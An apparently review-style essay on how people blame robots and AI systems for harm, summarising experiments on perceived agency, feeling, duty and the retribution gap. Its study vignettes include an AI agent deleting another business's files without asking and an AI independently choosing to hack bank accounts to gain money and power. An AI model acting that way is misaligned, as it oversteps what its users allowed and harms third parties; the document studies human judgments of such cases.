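There is even less evidence for the reverse prediction, that victims escape blame. In an online experiment, people saw humans treat a robot well or badly. In both cases, those who attributed more moral patiency to the robot also attributed more moral agency to it. This counts against a simple trade-off between the two, but it could also have happened because some participants tended to give higher ratings on both measures.

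Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 video clips of violence against a human or a robot. Participants judged the abuse about equally immoral for both victims, which suggests that a robot isn't always hard to pity. But they judged a robot that fought back more harshly than a human who did. Being a victim may therefore excuse a robot less than it excuses a person, perhaps because people expect a robot never to hurt anyone. Testing whether being a victim excuses a robot at all would require a comparison with a robot that attacked without provocation.

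Typecasting also suggests that a victim should seem less of an agent. The harm-made mind experiments don't support this. In the original study, harm raised the perceived agency of the robot George, and in the later replications it had no clear effect.

### A better experiment

A direct test would keep the robot the same and change only its role. One group could read that a delivery robot deliberately blocked an ambulance, another that it deliberately cleared a path for one, and a third that vandals had beaten it. A fourth would read that it chose an efficient route, which requires planning but raises no moral issue. All participants would then read about two unrelated events set a week later. In one, the robot damages a parked bicycle, and participants say how much it is to blame. In the other, a stranger kicks the robot, and they say how much it could suffer and how wrong the kick was.

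The harm done to the robot should be unrelated to the damage it causes, such as a beating the week before it damages the bicycle. If a hacker had forced the robot to damage the bicycle, people would blame it less because the hacker was in control, whether or not they saw the robot as a victim. Each participant should read only one version, so that nobody has to choose between two nearly identical robots. If the real effect were as small as a *d* of 0.25, each group would need about 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

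The choice of machine also matters, because many people already rate a chatbot's capacity for pain at or near zero. Those ratings could hardly fall after the chatbot did something wrong, so a null result would mean little. Ratings of a robot animal that reacts to touch would have more room to rise or fall. Including a human courier in the same stories would also help. If ratings changed with the courier's role but not with the robot's, that would mean people typecast each other but not machines. If they changed with neither, the problem would be with the hypothesis itself.

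## When people blame an AI system for harm

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave priority doses of Covid vaccine to only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. The leadership apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recalls that protesters also blamed the algorithm, chanting "Algorithm sucks".

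When people hold an AI system responsible for harm, they may mean that it caused the harm, deserves blame, deserves punishment or owes compensation. Suppose a boy kicks a ball through a neighbour's window. The ball broke the glass, the neighbour blames the boy, and his parents decide not to punish him but pay for a new pane. People can likewise make one of these judgments about an AI system without making the others. Some experiments seem to disagree about whether people hold AI responsible only because the researchers asked for different judgments.

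### What goes into blame

In the path model of blame, which Malle and two colleagues published in 2014, people first ask whether someone caused a bad event and then whether that person meant to. Blame for intentional harm depends on the person's reasons, while blame for unintentional harm depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Knowledge matters in both cases, because people can hardly intend or prevent something they have no idea will happen.

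The table applies these questions to the earlier story in which an AI system fixed a restaurant's slow website by deleting another business's files.

| What blame needs | Question about the AI system | Does perceived agency help to answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Did it delete the files? | No |
| A norm that applied | Should it have asked first? | No |
| Intention | Did it mean to delete someone else's data? | Yes, because intending something is close to planning it |
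| Knowledge | Did it know whose files they were? | Partly, because knowledge also depends on what information it had |
| Ability to do otherwise | Could it have held back? | Yes, if people think it has self-control |

Perceived agency therefore provides much of the basis for blame, which may be why it correlated with judgments of deserved punishment in the 2007 survey. But blame also requires a harm or a broken rule, which may be why Cicero scored higher than the self-driving car for agency but lower for moral agency.

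Bigman and colleagues (2019), in *Holding Robots Responsible*, give a similar list for machines. They expect people to hold a robot responsible if it seems aware of its situation, acts intentionally and has free will, and more so if it looks human or can do a lot of harm. They also think ordinary people who call a robot autonomous are mostly referring to its mental capacities, not its independence from human guidance.

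Nguyen and colleagues tested the path model on the people and companies around an AI system. Participants acted as mock jurors, and each read two of four stories. For each story, they answered yes-or-no questions about who had caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it and who could have done so, and then divided the fault among the parties. The model was fairly good at predicting who got more blame. When one party had more of the duty and ability than another, it got at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares. The model was poor at predicting how much blame each party got. When participants gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

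### The capacity to choose

Brown University (2014) describes two experiments in which Monroe, Dillon and Malle looked for the traits that make people blame someone. In the first, 197 people each read about one of five characters: a normal human, a human whose thoughts couldn't control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. The character broke seven rules of varying seriousness, and participants rated how much blame it deserved for each violation.

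Ladak and colleagues report that people put the most blame on the normal human and, despite its metal body, the cyborg. The AI in a human body got less blame, followed by the human without control and the robot. The best predictors of blame were whether people thought the character could make an intentional choice and was free from others' control. Having a soul made no difference to blame, even though 68% of the 124 people in the second experiment said they believed in souls.

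The human without control is the most useful character for separating agency from experience. He could presumably feel as much as anyone, yet he received little blame, so being able to feel is not enough to attract blame. The cyborg is less informative because its human brain gives it both feelings and the ability to choose.

Even the robot received blame close to the midpoint of the scale, which is high for something people think can't choose. Perhaps some participants thought an advanced robot could choose, while others rated how bad the act was rather than how much the robot was to blame.

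The finding about control by others is in some tension with Bigman and colleagues' view that independence from human guidance matters little. Freedom from control by others is also the condition machines most often fail to meet. In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022), participants who explained their judgments often described AI systems as programmed and so as not intending what they did. They saw humans as either fully responsible or guilty of no more than a mistake.

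Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue that when people blame someone, they consider only whether that particular agent could choose, without consulting their general beliefs about free will. This could explain the apparent inconsistency of excusing a machine because of its programming but not a man because of his genes and upbringing. A programmer is an obvious outside controller, and most people don't think of genes that way.

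### A robot, a man and a company make the same choice

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 Americans read a story in which Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story varied in whether Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot "which can make its own decisions", and in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. In some versions, a dry season left many people seriously ill. In others, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt.

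Knowledge had the largest effect on blame, accounting for about 22% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent. Participants thought the action equally wrong whoever did it, but they blamed the man and the firm about equally and generally blamed the robot somewhat less.

Participants were as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the man did. They could also have said that it merely "knew", in quotation marks, but they didn't prefer this weaker version, which suggests that they meant the claim literally. But the story had told them that Jarvis knew and, in the robot's case, that it made its own decisions. The experiment therefore shows how people judge blame once they have been given these grounds for it. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that people often don't assume such grounds unprompted. In a related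 paper, Kneer and Stuart (2021) found that people attributed more mental states and more blame to AI systems that seemed more cognitively sophisticated.

The strangest result was that the robot got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that participants sensed a danger of excusing the humans responsible. This is possible, but participants answered questions only about Jarvis, so the results don't show whether they blamed the farming company instead. The evidence is also weak, because each version had only about 43 participants and the drop in blame was just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not quite significant when it didn't.

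### Different duties for robots

Experiments with sacrifice dilemmas show that robots don't get less blame than humans for every choice, so lower perceived agency can't be the only reason they sometimes do. In a typical dilemma, doing nothing lets four people die, and acting kills one person to save the four.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgments of human and robot agents in two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person for the many, and blamed it more than the human when it didn't. Three further studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, with the reverse pattern for humans. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that people in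 both Japan and the United States put extra blame on robots that fail to intervene.

The reversal suggests that people apply a different norm to machines. Perhaps they forgive a man who can't bring himself to kill someone, but don't excuse a robot in the same way. If so, the robot's apparent lack of feeling increases the blame. Appearance also matters. A robot with a human shape got about as much blame as a human did, while more mechanical robots got more blame for letting the larger group die.

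The pattern doesn't extend to every dilemma. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, describes a military case in which a pilot or an AI is ordered to launch a missile that could harm bystanders. People blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the AI equally for both. A pilot has a duty to a chain of command, and participants may have been less sure what duty an AI has to its commanders. Laakasuo doubts that perceived mind alone can explain such differences, partly because they appear for some decisions but not others.

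Across several experiments by Malle and colleagues, only about 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming a robot.

### Whether perceived feeling adds to blame

There are reasons to expect people to blame an AI more if they think it can feel. Joo argues that an agent needs social and emotional abilities to understand how its actions affect other people. The philosopher Fricker, whom Stuart and Kneer discuss, thinks that we blame people mainly to make them feel sorry. That would be pointless if the wrongdoer couldn't feel anything, and so would punishment meant to hurt.

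In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's agency and experience from 1 to 7 and divided responsibility between the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. With the other rating held constant, the AI's share of responsibility was 4.1 percentage points higher for each extra point of experience, but only 1.0 percentage point higher for each extra point of agency.

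This is the opposite of what most theories of blame predict, though it resembles Ladak and colleagues' finding that perceived experience helps predict the moral agency of AI systems. Part of the difference comes from the scale. Experience ratings are bunched near the bottom, so one point is a bigger step relative to their spread. In the control group of Joo's next study, experience ratings were about half as spread out as agency ratings. Adjusting for this would reduce the ratio from 4:1 to about 2:1.

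The rest could reflect what kind of people give high ratings. The experience questions asked whether the AI could feel emotions and had a personality. Someone who thinks photo software has a personality may already treat it as a kind of person, which includes blaming it for harm.

Joo then ran two experiments. In one, some of the 163 participants read that the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. In the other, with 101 people, the AI was Tony, who played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Both descriptions raised blame for the AI, but they also raised perceived agency and perceived experience together, so the experiments can't show which of the two increased the blame. Tony's description also said outright that he could act with intention, which is one of the ingredients of blame.

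Nguyen and colleagues found only weak, non-significant correlations between the share of fault that jurors gave to the AI system and perceived agency (.12) or perceived experience (.11). But the jurors rated the minds of AI systems they use in daily life, while they assigned fault to a system in a story. A juror who thinks her own chatbot doesn't plan could still believe that a file-deleting agent does. Joo used a better test, asking about the mind of the AI that had done wrong.

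None of these experiments raised perceived feeling while keeping perceived agency the same, so the claim that perceived feeling adds to blame rests mainly on correlations.

### AI agents that choose their own methods

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments for current AI agents. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. The versions differed in how much the AI decided for itself, and about 54 people read each one. Participants gave the user and the AI separate ratings from 0 to 100.

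| What happens | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money, and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's blame falls after the first row because asking for money is not a crime. The AI does the same hacking in every version, but its blame rises by 26 points when it chooses the method. Its blame doesn't rise further when it also chooses the goal, even though in that third version it wants the money as a means to power. Presumably, choosing an illegal method was already enough for people to see intention.

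People blamed the AI a fair amount even when it only followed orders. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, with an AI giving the instructions and a human doing the hacking, to see how much blame a person would get.

| Role | Blame for a human | Blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Carries out the order | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Only asks for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chooses to hack | 93.9 | 73.8 |

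In every role, the AI got 20 to 40 points less blame than the human. The gap was widest for carrying out an order, which fits the idea that blame depends on the ability to do otherwise. Someone who robs a bank because a chatbot told him to could have refused, and people may doubt that an AI can refuse an order.

Carro and Lagnado described machines with different amounts of autonomy but didn't ask people how much agency they saw in them. Their results show that a machine's described autonomy affects blame, but it is only a reasonable guess that perceived planning or self-control explains why.

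### Whether blaming the AI lets people off

A company might hope that people who blame its chatbot will blame the company less. Whether experiments show this depends partly on how they measure responsibility. If participants must divide 100% of the responsibility, any share they give the AI reduces the share left for others.

Joo asked participants to divide blame in two studies and to rate each party separately in another. In the first study, where shares had to add up to 100, each extra point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 more points of blame for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. In the experiment with Tay, participants rated each party separately. Blame for the AI rose, while blame for the others didn't change significantly and, if anything, rose slightly. In the experiment with Tony, shares again had to add up to 100, and the AI's share rose while the company's fell. But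 Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither change would be significant by the usual two-sided test. The company still got more blame than the AI.

However, adding another party can reduce the blame people give the user, even when they rate each party on a separate scale. Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had ignored or skipped security tests. People held the developer about as responsible for causing the harm as whoever had chosen the hacking. The user's ratings fell, while the AI's hardly changed. In another experiment, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2. These comparisons are between separate experiments with different participants, so they are somewhat tentative. Still, an extra culprit seems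 to make the user look less important, even if it is only one half of the same AI system.

Having a person nearby can also protect the machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of a paper that Awad and colleagues published in 2020, looked at cars in which one driver can correct the other. Blame for the machine averaged 75.56 in a fully autonomous car and was significantly lower when a human shared control. Sharing by itself doesn't explain this, because the machine also got more blame when its co-driver was another machine. Nor did people think the machine was the worse driver, since they rated humans and machines as equally competent. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise the final version, the machine got off more lightly when both drivers had made a mistake. (Even passengers who had no control over the car got some blame, apparently for getting in.)

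Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used stories based on publicised failures, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked almost only light-skinned winners. When the outcome was a moral violation, people judged the AI's actions to be more wrong, but their judgements of the organisation, programmers and users neither rose nor fell. This is only partly reassuring, because one might have expected people to think worse of an organisation whose contest turned out to be racist. Only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure that there had been one. People who perceived more mind in the AI also saw its actions as more intentional and more wrong.

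People may also blame an AI more readily when it suits them. Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian in which participants who shared decisions with an AI took responsibility for good outcomes and gave more of it to the AI for bad ones. Most of the other experiments use stories about strangers, so they may understate how readily people shift blame to an AI when they have something to lose.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that when people blame one AI for harm, they can also blame AIs that had nothing to do with it. In earlier research, people similarly held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for the crime.

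### What happens when the AI can't be at fault

In the first round of Nguyen and colleagues' study, 36% of the jurors who passed the attention checks gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. Jurors blamed it much more often when it had leaked a manuscript (40%) or deleted data (37%) than when it had helped with a fake kidnapping (16%) or a weight-loss plan (10%). In the manuscript and data stories, the company that deployed the system had also contributed to the harm, so blaming the AI didn't simply mean blaming the company less.

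Jurors who blamed the AI disagreed about how independently it had acted. One gave it 65% of the blame because it deleted the data without checking, and gave none to the company, which hadn't been directly involved. Another gave it 35% and pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

In the second round, jurors learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault. They then divided the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. Three of them had started with the same figures for the leaked manuscript.

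| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror with 55% treated the AI's fault as the company's. The juror with 47% scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The juror with 30% excused the company and put much more blame than before on the victim, who had written the manuscript.

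If the company should take over all of the AI's fault, jurors misassigned some of it in 73% of the 97 cases in which a juror had blamed the AI. If everyone else's share should instead rise in proportion, the figure is 27%. The researchers don't endorse either standard. The lower figure may also include some noise, because people rarely give exactly the same numbers twice, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time without the new information.

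Under many American rules, a victim's compensation shrinks with their own share of the fault, and under the strictest rules a victim with any fault gets nothing. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who stands closest to a machine and absorbs too much of the blame.

### Different questions, different answers

Much of the apparent disagreement about whether people judge machines more or less harshly than humans comes from differences in the questions study participants were asked.

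| Study | What participants judged | The machine compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Monroe, Dillon and Malle | Blame for breaking rules | Less |
| Malle and colleagues | Blame for not sacrificing one to save many | More |
| Stuart and Kneer | Wrongness of polluting groundwater | About the same |
| Stuart and Kneer | Blame for polluting groundwater | Somewhat less |
| Carro and Lagnado | Causing a theft, and blame for it | Less |

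Wrongness is mainly about the act and blame is about the agent, so it makes sense that judgments of wrongness hardly depend on who acted. Causing harm is also different from being to blame for it. In the version where the AI only followed orders, people rated the AI 62 for causing the loss and 47 for blame, and the user 82 and 87. Ladak and colleagues' measure of moral agency averages a question about wrongness with one about responsibility, so it can't detect such differences.

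Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. Someone who blames a company and a customer equally may still expect the company to pay more because it can afford to.

The format of a study also affects how much blame people give an AI. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI agent about 74 out of 100 for blame, while three-quarters of the individual judgments in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave the AI system no fault. But the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study had just been trained in what counts as legal fault, they had to divide a fixed total, and in some of their stories a human had clearly done most of the harm.

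### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) describes a problem that compensation can't solve. When something causes serious harm, people want somebody punished. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm. But a robot isn't a fit target for punishment, and its makers may have done nothing to deserve it. Danaher worries that people will then pick a scapegoat.

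Danaher's gap differs from the better-known responsibility gap, which concerns who deserves blame and arises when nobody is truly responsible for what an autonomous machine does. Because Danaher's gap depends on what people want, psychologists can test part of it.

Some evidence suggests that people want to punish machines. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they attributed hardly any mental states to them. The same people doubted that the punishment would deter anything or amount to retribution, and they were unwilling to let an AI own the assets it would need to pay a fine. The workers who switched off their critical robot boss seem to have acted on a similar urge.

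The gap may be narrower than Danaher fears, since many harms involve human carelessness. Both developers in Carro and Lagnado's experiments had neglected security, so participants who blamed them weren't scapegoating them. A proper test would need a developer and a user who had both taken every reasonable precaution, and would let participants answer that nobody should be punished.

Legal liability can ensure that victims are compensated without anyone having to establish what state of mind, if any, the machine had. Nguyen and colleagues describe two routes. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, its whole share of fault would pass to the company that deployed it. If they treated it like a product, some legal systems would make the company pay even when it had been careful, as EU rules do for AI products released from December 9, 2026. Neither route gives people the satisfaction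 of seeing someone punished, so a cyclist's family could be fully compensated for a crash and still want someone to show remorse.

Perceived experience may matter more for punishment than for any other part of blame. As long as people think an AI system feels nothing, deleting it is closer to scrapping a faulty lift than to punishing a wrongdoer. If they came to believe it could suffer, punishing it would start to make sense to them, and some of the same people would start to object that it was cruel.
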